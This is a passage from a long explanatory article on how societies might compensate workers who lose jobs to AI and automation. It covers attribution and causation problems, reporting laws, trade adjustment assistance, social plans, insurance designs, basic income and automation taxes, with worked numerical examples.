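3. The rate starts at 12%. It rises by 5.6 points because the firm displaced so many workers, and falls by 3 points for retraining some of them and by 2 points for preventing accidents.
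4. The firm pays 12.6% of $500,000, or $63,000. Of this, $25,200 goes towards lower payroll taxes and $37,800 into a public fund, which would pay dividends to citizens and help displaced workers.

The calculation depends on the percentages in the first step, which Syed and colleagues assume for illustration. If the firm persuaded an auditor that AI and robots had contributed 40% instead of 55%, it would pay $44,100. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that attribution is imprecise when people and machines work closely together, and that firms may pass off replacing workers as helping them. They report encouraging results from a simulation but don't give the figures needed to judge them.

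One proposed method for finding the percentages is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Suppose a courier alone can earn the firm $40 an hour, a delivery robot alone can earn nothing, and together they earn $100. If the courier is counted first, she adds $40 and the robot adds $60. If the robot is counted first, it adds nothing and she adds $100. Averaging the two orders credits her with $70 and the robot with $30. This is a reasonable way to divide a joint product, but it is a convention. Without the robot, the firm would lose $60 an hour, twice the $30 credited to it.

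The percentages divide income between machines and people, so even perfect ones would not show whether the income came from creating wealth or extracting it. If the delivery firm drove out its rivals and raised its prices, it might record an extra $1.4 million a month while delivering no more parcels. At the same percentages, the ledger would credit AI and robots with $220,000 of the increase, although all of it came from charging customers more. The proposed rate rises with market concentration, but a firm can dominate a market because it extracts wealth or because it is better than its rivals.

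## Proving who lost a job to a machine

Even if officials could correctly measure the income from machines, they would not know which workers had lost out. To compensate those workers, they would need to establish who lost a job, whether automation was the cause, and how much worse off each person is as a result.

Payroll records usually show who lost a job, though they miss people whom the employer would otherwise have hired. Officials also have to decide whether the machine caused the loss and how much the worker lost. The answers depend on what the employer would have done without the machine and what the worker's life would have been like in the old job, neither of which anyone can observe.

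### A claims office with two reasons to cut jobs

Suppose a company employs 1,000 clerks, who each handle 1,000 insurance claims a year. In one quarter it installs AI that lets each clerk handle 1,250 claims a year, loses a customer that supplied a fifth of its claims, and stops hiring. It now has 800,000 claims a year and needs only 640 clerks. Over the next year 140 clerks leave for reasons of their own, and the company lays off 220, starting with the newest.

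Either event alone would have left the company needing 800 clerks. After the 140 departures, it would have laid off only the 60 newest. A natural test of cause, whether a clerk would have kept her job without the AI, gives strange results here.

- The 60 newest clerks would have lost their jobs without the AI, because the customer left. They would also have lost them if the customer had stayed, because of the AI. By this test, neither event caused their layoffs.
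- The other 160 would have kept their jobs if either event had not happened. By the same test, the AI caused all 160 layoffs, and so did the loss of the customer.

The averaging rule that divided the courier's income with the robot would attribute 110 layoffs to each event, but it does not identify which 110 people should receive compensation. Compensating for the hiring freeze is even harder because no one knows who would have filled the 140 vacancies.

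The two events may also be connected. If the customer left because its own AI now handles its claims, machines account for all 220 layoffs. Or the company may have bought its AI to save money after the customer left. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research by Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs, which suggests that such combinations are common. The share of Americans in routine jobs held steady during economic growth but fell sharply in recessions, so machines tend to replace people when weak demand could also explain the layoffs.

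### The size of one worker's loss

Gina, one of the 160, earned $50,000 a year. She spends three months out of work and then takes a job that pays $38,000, so she loses $21,500 in the first year and $12,000 in each later year. Ignoring interest and pay rises, her total loss is $129,500 if she would otherwise have stayed for ten years, but $33,500 if the company would have closed her department after two years anyway.

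Economists can estimate average losses by comparing displaced workers with similar people who kept their jobs. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan did this for long-serving workers in Pennsylvania in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993). Several years after losing their jobs, these workers still earned about 25% less than they otherwise would have. Their pay began to fall about three years before they left, so a compensation scheme that compared their new wage with their last one would have missed part of the loss.

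*Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers who lose a job to AI take about five weeks longer to find a new one, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most. Such averages are a poor guide to what any one worker has lost. Officials can check a worker's age and wages, but not how much she enjoyed her old job or whether she turned down a better-paid one. She would receive more compensation if she exaggerated her enjoyment and concealed the offer.

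### Voluntary deals among many workers

George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990) that this kind of private information can prevent a deal that would benefit everyone. Suppose machines would save an employer $12,000 a year for each worker they replace. Each worker would lose either $5,000 or $15,000, with equal probability, and only the worker knows which. Any worker can refuse and keep the old job, so the employer can install the machines only if everyone agrees. The average loss is about $10,000, so the savings would usually cover everyone's losses.

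1. Workers who would lose $15,000 refuse to accept less.
2. A worker who would lose $5,000 can claim to lose $15,000. She will be honest only if honesty pays about as well, or if her claim might sink the deal.
3. In a large group, one person's claim hardly affects whether the deal goes ahead, so she risks little by exaggerating.
4. The employer therefore has to pay nearly everyone about $15,000, which is more than it saves.

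The employer can do somewhat better with cleverer rules, such as cancelling the deal when too many people report large losses. But even if it gave up its whole saving, no voluntary scheme could reach agreement more than 41% of the time with ten workers. With a hundred workers, the limit is about once in 300 attempts, even though the savings would almost always exceed the losses. Mailath and Postlewaite proved that, in problems like this, the chance of agreement falls towards zero as the group grows, unless somebody outside the group contributes money.

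Employers can automate without the agreement of most displaced workers. A government can also impose a scheme that pays every displaced worker $10,000. The savings from automation would cover the payments, but half of the workers would get $5,000 more than they lost and the other half $5,000 less. The change would pass the Kaldor-Hicks test but would not be a Pareto improvement.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

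Employers know best why they cut jobs, but they have reasons to misreport it. A company may seem more modern and efficient to investors if it blames AI for layoffs than if it blames the loss of a customer, which suggests it is in trouble. The same company may prefer not to discuss AI with its staff and the public. Fortune (2024) described such mixed messages at the delivery company UPS. Its chief executive said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make its largest ever layoffs possible, but a spokesperson then said that AI was not replacing workers.

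Compensation would give employers another incentive to overstate or understate automation's role in layoffs, depending on who pays. If a public fund pays, the claims office can help its former clerks at no cost to itself by blaming the AI for all 220 layoffs. If the company has to pay, it will blame the customer instead.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The count leaves out the claims office's 140 unfilled vacancies and layoffs at companies that didn't mention AI, but it includes layoffs at any company that blamed AI only for appearances. Goldman also used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026, more than twice the average monthly rate in the count.

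Another count, by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, fell from 38,579 AI-related job cuts in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. AI's real effect on employment can hardly have shrunk by 97% in five months. A few large announcements or a change in what companies chose to say could explain much of the drop. The count rose again in November, and *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) gives a total of 142,393 for the year so far, or 21% of all announced cuts.

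Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in April that whether or not individual jobs were being replaced by AI, "the money for those roles is". A company that dismisses clerks to pay for data centres might honestly attribute the layoffs to AI, but they are not displacement in the strict sense, because the company has not given the clerks' work to a machine.

New York was the first state to ask employers on an official form whether automation contributed to layoffs. Large employers there must notify the state before mass layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a box to mark if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. An employer that marks it must name the technology. In nearly a year, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*, the state received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering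 nearly 28,300 workers. No employer gave AI as a reason. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) lists Amazon, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs among those employers.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who posts as random walker, treats the empty boxes on New York's WARN forms as evidence that companies elsewhere have blamed AI for layoffs it did not cause. But the form may undercount layoffs caused by automation. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) notes that the state never amended the law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. They may also be unsure what counts as automation and whether it must be the only reason for a layoff.

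Liberty Street Economics reports that very few firms in a regional survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York said they had laid people off because of AI. This suggests that the true number of such layoffs was low, though probably not zero. Some firms had cut back on hiring because of AI, which New York's form would not show.

### Laws that would record the cause

California's new law uses a more explicit test. From July 2027, employers who give notice of a mass layoff caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automation will have to describe the work that the technology will take over. The claims office could still argue that the customer's departure was the real reason. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that earlier drafts also required employers to report hiring freezes. One draft covered freezes "directly and primarily due to" automation. A later draft covered only those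 caused entirely by automation, so the claims office would not have had to report its 140 vacancies. Legislators then dropped the hiring-freeze requirement.

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would require listed companies and federal agencies to report every quarter the vacancies they left open because of AI, as well as layoffs "substantially due to" it. They would also report how many people they hired because of AI and how many workers are in retraining. The Labor Department could extend the requirement to large private companies. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the bill in November 2025. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026, but neither bill has become law.

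Such reports could show which industries are losing jobs, but they would give only totals and wouldn't identify individual workers. They are also most reliable when employers lose little by answering honestly. Another New York proposal would give workers displaced by automation 90 days of continued employment or equivalent wages, or else retraining. That would help the workers, but it would also give their employers a reason to deny that automation was the cause.

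### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The United States has long paid some workers based on why they lost their jobs, through a trade programme that Congress created in 1962. At first, workers qualified only if they could show that tariff cuts were the major cause of a rise in imports and that this rise was the major cause of their layoffs. No group of workers met this test until November 1969.

In 1974 Congress dropped the link to tariffs and required only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, even if they were not the largest cause. When a recession and a surge in imported cars hit the car industry around 1980, more than half a million people received payments in one year, at a cost of about $1.6 billion. Congress made the payments less generous the following year.

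Under the later rules, a group of three workers, a union, an employer or a state agency could petition the Labor Department. Investigators asked the employer about its sales and production, and often asked its customers whether they had switched to imports. An investigator looking into automation could not use customers as a source in this way, because they rarely know how much of a company's work is done by machines.

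Once the department had certified a group, each worker still had to apply. The programme offered retraining, help with job-search and moving costs, and income support after unemployment benefit ran out. Usually well under half of the certified workers took part. Many found jobs first, and others missed deadlines, had never heard of the programme or felt ashamed to claim.

The programme also reached few of the places that lost most from trade. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, found that for each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, an area received about 23 cents more per resident from Trade Adjustment Assistance and over $8 more per resident from disability benefits.

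Researchers disagree about how much the programme helped participants. A 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department, by Peter Schochet and colleagues at Mathematica, compared participants with similar unemployed people. Participants spent long periods in training and still earned roughly $3,300 less than the comparison group in the fourth year. But people with poor prospects may have been more likely to enrol, which would make the programme look worse than it was.

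Benjamin Hyman largely avoided this problem in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) by comparing workers whose cases happened to reach investigators who approved many more petitions with otherwise similar workers who got stricter ones. He estimated that the programme raised a worker's total earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. His method is convincing because approval depended partly on luck, but that is also a serious criticism of the test, since two groups of workers with equally good claims could get different answers.

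One part of the programme came close to compensation in the strict sense. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive half of the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. If Gina had been old enough and had lost her job to imports, she would have received the full $10,000, because half of her $12,000-a-year pay gap is $6,000 a year. Hyman and three colleagues later compared workers on either side of the age limit and found that those eligible for the payments returned to work sooner and earned more in total.

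Congress did not renew the programme when its authority expired in July 2022, and the Labor Department stopped certifying new groups. Workers already certified could keep their benefits. The programme had never covered people who lost their jobs to machines alone, so the claims office's clerks would not have qualified even under its most generous rules.

### A European fund with a looser test

The European Union began with a similar test. Its European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, started in 2007, helped workers who lost their jobs because of major changes in world trade. In 2009 the EU temporarily added those laid off because of the financial crisis. Since 2021 the fund has covered large restructurings of almost any kind, including those due to automation, usually if at least 200 people lose their jobs. The claims office's 220 layoffs would meet that threshold, and nobody would have to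 decide whether the AI or the customer caused them.

The fund does not, however, compensate the clerks for lost wages. It pays most of the cost of training, careers advice or help to start a business that a national government offers displaced workers, and it limits how much of the money can be spent on allowances. Although the EU no longer asks what caused the job losses, it has never had to measure how much each worker lost.

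The cause of a job loss matters only if a scheme treats people who lose their jobs to machines better than other unemployed people. American unemployment benefits do not. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a bill that would let the benefits last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. Like insurance that pays out based on an index, this trigger requires no proof from the individual.

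### A tax on the workers whom AI helps

Some economists propose sharing the gains from AI through the tax system, which would avoid hearings about individual layoffs. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) present a model in which such a tax can leave every worker better off. In the model, as AI improves, wages fall for workers it can replace, rise faster than national income for workers who help build it, and rise in line with national income for everyone else. Jackson and Kanik therefore leave the last group out when they calculate the tax.

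Suppose the other two groups are equally large and everyone in them earns $40,000 before AI. The table uses one set of values from the model and assumes the second group builds all the AI. Productivity is 1 when companies first find AI worth using.

| AI productivity | Wage of a worker AI can replace | Wage of a worker who helps build AI | Tax on builders that restores the others' old wage | Tax on builders that gives both groups equal incomes |
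|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $40,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | $20,000 | $80,000 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 16 | $10,000 | $160,000 | 19% | 47% |

The tax needed to restore the old wage rises at first and then falls, because the builders' pay eventually grows much faster than the other group's losses. The tax needed to give both groups equal incomes keeps rising. If a single company controls AI, a tax on its profits could eventually pay for restoring the old wage, but those profits are too small early on.

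These taxes do no economic damage in the model, because people work the same amount whatever they are paid. But the model applies one rate to workers whom AI harms and another to workers whom it helps, so officials have to know which group each worker belongs to. They could not rely on layoff notices, since everyone in the model stays employed and the harmed workers earn less. Job titles would not be enough either. Jackson and Kanik list managers both among the workers who can help build AI and among those who neither build it nor compete with it, and they note that a coder may compete with AI and also help train it.

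Suppose there are 100 workers in each group, productivity is 4, and officials rely on what people say about their own jobs. An honest builder pays $20,000 in tax and keeps $60,000. A builder who claims to be a victim of AI pays nothing, receives $20,000 and ends up with $100,000. If 20 builders do this, the other 80 must pay $30,000 each. If more than a third of the builders do it, the honest ones end up with less than the $40,000 they earned before AI, and the change is no longer a Pareto improvement.

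Officials could look at pay instead. That works perfectly in the model, where everyone in a group earns the same. In a real economy, a translator whose pay fell from $120,000 to $80,000 would owe the same ordinary income tax as an engineer whose pay doubled from $40,000 to $80,000. Comparing each person's pay with earlier years would show that the translator had lost $40,000, but not whether she lost it because of AI or because a client moved away.

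## Schemes designed to avoid the obstacles

A scheme can work without establishing why each worker lost income. Employers can pay workers in advance for accepting machines, insurers can pay when a public statistic changes, and governments can pay everyone or tax the machines.

### The dockers who sold their work rules

Until 1960, work rules on American West Coast docks protected jobs by limiting the cargo in each sling and setting the size of each gang. Some rules made longshoremen handle the same cargo twice. Their union, the ILWU, controlled the supply of labour in every port and could strike if employers ignored the rules.

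That October the union gave up most of these rules in exchange for a fund. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) sets up the fund and covers sling loads, repeated handling and gang sizes. ILWU Local 19's published copy, *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960), lists what employers gained, including the right to change methods of work and "utilize labor-saving devices", as long as they followed the safety rules.

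Employers paid $29 million in all, most of it at $5 million a year over five and a half years. A longshoreman with 25 years' service could take $7,920 on top of his pension when he retired at 65, or receive the money in monthly payments from age 62. Employers also promised not to lay off fully registered men, and the fund guaranteed them pay for 35 hours a week if machines reduced their work.

The deal avoided several obstacles. The men gave something in exchange for the money, so few people could call it a handout. Employers paid every year while the union could still strike, which eased the commitment problem. One association bargained for employers along the whole coast, so no firm that paid could lose business to a West Coast rival that did not. The retirement money depended only on age and service, so nobody had to prove that a machine had replaced him.

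The pay guarantee did depend on why work was lost, because it excluded losses from a slump. But trade grew, and the guarantee was never needed. In 1966 the two sides divided the unspent $13 million among the fully registered men, about $1,200 each, and raised the retirement payment to $13,000. Paul Hartman, in *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969), found that employers had saved far more than they had paid.

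Members approved the 1960 agreement by about two to one, so it bound many men who had voted against it. Casual workers and men with only partial registration did much of the same work but did not share in the fund. The men had given up their work rules in exchange for the fund before anyone knew how much work containers would remove. Containers then moved much of the packing and unpacking to inland warehouses, where other people did it. In 1971 the union demanded control of more container work, along with guarantees of work or pay. The employers refused, and the men struck for more than 130 days.

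Few workers threatened by software could make such a deal. A clerk whose employer can install a program overnight has no work rules to trade for compensation and usually has no union to negotiate the trade.

### Germany's social plans

German law gives workers part of this bargaining power even if they could never organise a strike. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer with more than 20 eligible employees must negotiate with the staff's elected works council before closing a plant, dismissing a large share of the workforce or introducing fundamentally new working methods. The council can delay the change but not veto it, and can insist on a social plan, a contract to compensate for or reduce the workers' economic losses. If the two sides cannot agree on a plan, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair writes one that binds them both.

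The claims office's 220 layoffs would require a plan because they exceed 10% of staff, the threshold for a workplace of that size. The works council would not have to show whether the AI or the lost customer had caused the layoffs. The people the office would otherwise have hired for its 140 unfilled vacancies would receive no payment.

Plans typically pay a lump sum based on wages and length of service, and half a month's pay per year of service is a common starting point. Gina, the clerk whose pay fell from $50,000 to $38,000, would receive about $8,300 under that formula for her four years at the company. Her loss was $33,500 if the department would have closed anyway after two years, and $129,500 if she would otherwise have stayed for ten. The formula avoids a dispute over which figure is right, but it pays newer workers little even if they lose a lot.

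A committee also has to consider what the company can afford, and must not endanger the remaining jobs. If the company is insolvent, the plan can cost no more than two and a half months' pay per dismissed worker, and normally no more than a third of the assets that would otherwise go to creditors. Workers therefore tend to receive least from failing firms, which have no gains from automation to share. A committee cannot impose a plan on a company less than four years old, so a start-up that replaces staff with machines within that time may owe them nothing.

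### Assets that pay out if robots take most jobs

Insurance can compensate workers who have no bargaining power, if somebody buys it in time. One economist has proposed a design that doesn't need an insurance company.

1. Define an event that anyone can check, such as the share of adults in the labour force falling from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years, before a set date.
2. Take an asset likely to keep its value whether or not this happens, such as a share in a worldwide index fund.
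3. Split each share into two tickets. The "robot ticket" becomes the whole share if the event happens, and the "no-robot ticket" becomes the whole share if it does not.
4. Sell robot tickets to workers and no-robot tickets to investors.

Suppose a share is worth $100 and there is a 5% chance that robots take most jobs. Ignoring interest and attitudes to risk, a robot ticket costs $5 and a no-robot ticket $95. A worker who spends $1,500 gets 300 robot tickets. If robots take most jobs, she owns shares worth $30,000. Otherwise, she loses her $1,500. An investor who buys a no-robot ticket for $95 will probably end up with a $100 share.

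The shares exist from the start, so nobody has to promise to find the money later. Workers cannot cheat, because no single worker can affect the proportion of adults in work. As the event becomes more likely, the price of robot tickets rises, and people who lose their jobs early can sell theirs.

The proposer also hoped that prices would give everyone a warning by showing how likely the event was, but they would do this imperfectly. If automation would triple the value of a share from $100 to $300, a robot ticket with a 5% chance of paying out is worth $15 and the whole share $110. The ticket then costs about 14% of the share's price, nearly three times the real chance.

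Few people seem to want this insurance. The proposer knew many people who said they were very worried about AI, but could not persuade any of them to pursue it. People seldom insure against a risk that seems remote, and once it seems close, the tickets are expensive. The rules on selling such assets to ordinary workers may also have to change.

The cost depends on how much of a career the worker wants to insure. If the risk is 1% a year, insuring one year's wages of $30,000 costs about $300 a year. Insuring 20 years' wages would cost around $6,000 a year, a fifth of her pay. If nine adults in ten had no work, she might reasonably expect the government to rescue everyone, including people who had bought no insurance. She might also doubt that her shares would be safe in such a country. The proposer answered this doubt by saying that society would suffer less if more people had insurance, but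 no single buyer can bring that about.

The design also covers only an extreme event. About 62% of American adults are in the labour force. If machines pushed half of them out of it, the share would fall to 31% and the robot tickets would pay nothing.

### Insurance against the decline of an occupation

The economist Robert Shiller proposed insurance tied to the average earnings of people who do the same kind of work. *Toward Livelihood Insurance*, a law article written after the Covid-19 pandemic, develops the idea with an example about restaurant workers. They earn an average of $25,000 in 2023, and a policy covers any fall in that average beyond the first 10%, or below $22,500. If the average drops to $20,000 in 2025, every policyholder receives $2,500.

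The policy pays whether the cause is a pandemic, automation or a change in taste. It also pays a restaurant worker the same amount if she finds a better job, so she doesn't lose her payout by looking for one. Shiller's original version paid only people who had also lost income themselves. That targets the money better, but the insurer must then investigate claims, and workers who expect to lose their jobs will be the most eager to buy.

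An occupation's average wage can mislead when machines remove people from the occupation. Suppose 800 experienced clerks earn $55,000 each and 200 new ones earn $30,000, for an average of $50,000. If software displaces the 200 new clerks and they take other work, the average among the remaining clerks rises to $55,000 and the policy pays nothing. An index that tracked the earnings of the original 1,000 people, wherever they went, would avoid this problem.

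*Toward Livelihood Insurance* gives several reasons why nobody sells livelihood insurance. Consumers do not understand it and will usually regret buying it, because the policies pay nothing in most years. A company that spent heavily on explaining it would soon face rivals selling the same thing. The article suggests that governments publish the income figures, run a marketplace and subsidise early buyers. It raises more doubts about compulsory insurance, because reluctant buyers would choose policies that returned most of their money in ordinary years and protected them poorly in a disaster.

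### Half the gap between the old wage and the new

Wage insurance has better evidence behind it because the United States ran it for years under Trade Adjustment Assistance, paying older workers half of any fall in their wages.

The subsidy narrows the gap between job offers. Suppose the old job paid $50,000. Without the subsidy, a job at $30,000 pays $10,000 less than one at $40,000. With it, workers would receive $40,000 and $45,000, so the difference is only $5,000. The subsidy should therefore lead workers to accept offers sooner and search harder, since any offer is worth more to them.

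*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) tested this with records of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. It compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. The study estimated that effect using workers whose firms had failed to qualify for trade assistance, then removed it from the results.

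Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Over four years they earned about $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, a 26% gain according to NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). Nearly all of the gain came from returning to work sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people settled for worse jobs. They also found no sign that people moved into growing industries, which supporters had hoped would happen.

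The wage insurance programme is estimated to have more than paid for itself, through extra taxes and lower unemployment benefits. If this is right, wage insurance avoids the obstacle that stops most other schemes, which is that the people who gain from automation have to give something up. But fewer than 0.3% of people making new claims for unemployment benefit were eligible. Under a scheme for millions, many more people would compete for the same vacancies, and some would find work only by taking jobs that others would have got.

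Small details in the rules have undermined similar schemes. A Canadian experiment replaced 75% of lost earnings but required workers to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, which many could not do. The same deadline would have excluded more than 40% of the eligible Americans who found work, because they took longer than 26 weeks. A German scheme required approval before the worker started the new job, and few took part.

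Wage insurance replaces little of a large loss. The American scheme capped payments at $10,000, about a thirteenth of Gina's loss over ten years. It paid nothing to people who never found another job, though they had lost the most.

Litan has argued for wage insurance since the 1980s, and in 2026 set out the design and cost of "transition insurance" for workers who lose their jobs to AI. American recipients of wage insurance drew about $5,600 each on average. If a million people a year started to claim at that rate, wage insurance would cost roughly $5.6 billion a year, or $35 for each of 160 million workers, before any savings.

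Existing unemployment insurance could also do more. According to AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss*, some employers' contributions rise when they lay people off, but only up to a cap, so a firm that dismisses thousands may not bear the full cost. Many freelancers don't contribute and can't expect benefits. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favours repairing this general system over creating a special one. One reader commented that the article did not address the possibility of AI eventually replacing all human labour.

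### What people would insure if they did not know their own risk

In *Automation, unemployment, and insurance*, Parr (2022) argues that governments owe displaced workers at least the protection that people would have bought in a fair insurance market. In this market, everyone would have the same amount to spend and would know the average risk of losing a job to a machine, but not their own risk. The argument adapts an idea of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin.

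Parr expects most people to insure their income first. But they also value the skills, company and standing that come with a job, and cash replaces none of these. They would also buy retraining and policies that create new jobs, and perhaps a basic income. Parr thinks they would reject taxes that slow automation, unless automation is extremely fast, because this protection would mean giving up the cheaper goods and pleasanter work that automation brings.

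The argument requires only that most people want work, so a government need not declare that work is good for people, which many would dispute. It also answers the objection that winners owe losers nothing, because the losers' claim to compensation rests on an insurance policy that both groups would have bought.

The weak point is the price of retraining. Suppose a course costs $10,000 per displaced worker and one in ten people will need it, which adds $1,000 to everyone's premium. If the course leads to jobs for most of those who take it, people might well pay the extra premium. If it does so for only one in twenty, each new job costs $200,000, and people would probably rather have the cash. Parr leaves such questions to the evidence, but they can be hard to settle, as the conflicting studies of American trade assistance show.

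Any insurance also depends on most people keeping their jobs, so that they can pay for the few who lose theirs. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, recommends insurance if AI causes a temporary rise in unemployment, and a guaranteed income if joblessness becomes widespread and lasting.

### Equal payments to everyone

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, from a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025, and the record was $3,284 in 2022. Residents do not have to be poor or unemployed to receive it, so claiming it does not reveal that a worker has lost her job, and she does not have to prove why she lost it.

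Such a payment is a poor way to compensate people for particular losses. In the country of a million people, 100 machines displace 100,000 workers, who each lose $15,000 a year. Suppose this time that prices stay the same and a few thousand owners keep the entire saving of $1.9 billion a year. The government taxes the owners $1.5 billion a year and can spend the money in either of two ways.

| | Displaced worker | Worker who keeps her job |
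|---|---|---|
| No payment | −$15,000 | $0 |
| The money goes only to displaced workers | $0 | $0 |
| The money goes to everyone equally | −$13,500 | +$1,500 |

Fully compensating displaced workers through equal payments to everyone would cost $15 billion a year, almost eight times what the machines save. In general, if a share *d* of the population has lost its income, a universal payment costs 1/*d* times as much as one that goes only to those people. That is ten times as much when a tenth have lost their income, but only about 1.1 times as much when nine-tenths have. In the second case, there is little point in paying officials to identify who qualifies.

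The source of the money matters as much as the size of the payment. If everyone paid a $1,500 tax to fund a $1,500 dividend, nobody would be better off.

There is limited evidence that people would stop working if they received a basic income. Damon Jones and Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on overall employment, although more people worked part-time. In a German experiment, people who received €1,200 a month for three years worked about as much as a comparison group. Americans on low incomes who received $1,000 a month worked a little over an hour less per week. All of these payments were too small or ended too soon to show what people would do with a full income for life. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) notes that no country has permanently adopted a basic income.

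Alaska also shows how a majority can cut a payment it receives itself. The state constitution protects the money in the fund but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend because low oil prices had caused a budget deficit. The state's supreme court upheld the veto, and politicians have argued over the amount almost every year since.

### Shares in the machines

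Some technology leaders would rather give people capital than income. In 2021 Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed that large American companies contribute shares worth 2.5% of their market value to a public fund each year, and that landowners contribute 2.5% of the value of their land. He calculated that within ten years each adult could receive about $13,500 a year if company and land values roughly doubled. The Sling, a publication on competition policy, accuses "tech bros" of peddling "universal basic capital" as a remedy for job losses.

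Growiec and colleagues survey schemes in which everyone holds an equal claim on the income from capital, for instance through a public fund to which large firms must transfer part of their stock. People could not sell their claims, since otherwise the poorest would probably sell first and ownership would become concentrated again.

A fund that buys or receives company shares early partly solves the commitment problem. The public owns its portion before anyone knows how large the gains will be, whereas a tax takes the gains from owners who have already become rich. The payments also grow with the value of the companies, so no legislature has to vote for each increase. A later government could still spend the fund on something else.

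Until AI is enormously profitable, a fund of realistic size would pay very little. If the public owned a tenth of AI companies worth $10 trillion, and the fund paid out 4% a year, each of 340 million Americans would receive about $118. Paying everyone $15,000 a year at that rate would require a fund of about $128 trillion, more than the American stock market was worth in 2025. This is a bigger problem for a plan to help workers who lose their jobs next year than for one meant for a future without jobs.

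### Taxing the right machines

Taxes on automation can pay for any of these schemes and discourage machines that do more harm than good. The worker in the earlier example earns $20,000 and could earn $14,000 elsewhere, so she loses $6,000 a year when a machine replaces her. The government could charge her employer exactly that amount each year for the machine.

- If the machine costs $1,000 a year, the employer pays $7,000 in all and still saves $13,000 by installing it. The tax repays the worker in full.
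- If the machine costs $15,000, the employer would have to pay $21,000, so the worker keeps her job. This machine would have caused a net loss of $1,000.

The tax works here because it equals her loss. If another worker could immediately find an equally good job, the same tax would block a $15,000 machine even though it would produce a net gain of $5,000. A government that cannot measure each worker's loss has to set a single rate, which will block some useful machines or allow some harmful ones.

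A government that taxes automation has to decide what to tax. A factory can replace ten packers with a robot arm or with a better conveyor belt, but a tax on robots would fall only on the arm. It would also fall on a robot in a new factory, which may replace nobody. A "token tax" charges for the small units of text that AI models read and write, so it would charge a doctor checking a diagnosis as much as a program doing a clerk's job if both used the same number of tokens.

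Growiec and colleagues compare taxes by their effect on inequality, assuming that everyone receives an equal share of the revenue. In their framework, production needs physical capital, such as robots and computer chips, and instructions, which can come from people or AI. The scarcer of these two inputs earns more. If AI could do every essential task, instructions would become abundant, and almost all income would eventually go to the owners of physical capital.

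| What the government taxes | Does it need a definition of automation? | Lasting effect on income inequality | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capital | No | Lower | Owners can move capital abroad |
| Robots or AI chips | Yes | Lower | Firms can relabel or relocate machines |
| Permits to build robots or chips | Yes | Lower | Countries must agree on limits and enforce them |
| Use of AI models (token tax) | Yes | None | AI software earns a shrinking share of income |
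| Energy or land | No | Somewhat lower | Natural resources earn under 5% of income |
| Consumption | No | Somewhat lower | Displaced workers pay it too |

A token tax has the advantage of targeting AI companies, whose ownership is even more concentrated than that of other capital, but its revenue could fall even as the economy grows. Suppose AI software earns 20% of a national income of $100 billion, and the government takes a tenth of that, or $2 billion. If the economy later grows to $1 trillion while software's share falls to 1%, the same tax raises only $1 billion. Revenue would fall from 2% of national income to 0.1% while more people need support.

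That decline is a prediction, and a few AI companies with little competition might keep their share for a long time. The framework also leaves out how people and firms would respond to each tax. It measures success by inequality across the whole population, which can fall while a displaced clerk remains much worse off than before she lost her job.

Some people want to slow automation as well as raise money from it. Anthropic, an AI company, says it would support regulations and incentives to manage the pace of displacement if disruption became too great for the economy to absorb. It wants the rules to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

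Many countries already tax capital, energy, land and consumption, though governments seldom reserve the money for displaced workers. No country seems to have enacted a general tax on robots or AI use. The European Parliament rejected the idea of a robot tax in 2017. South Korea's "robot tax" of the same year only reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation.

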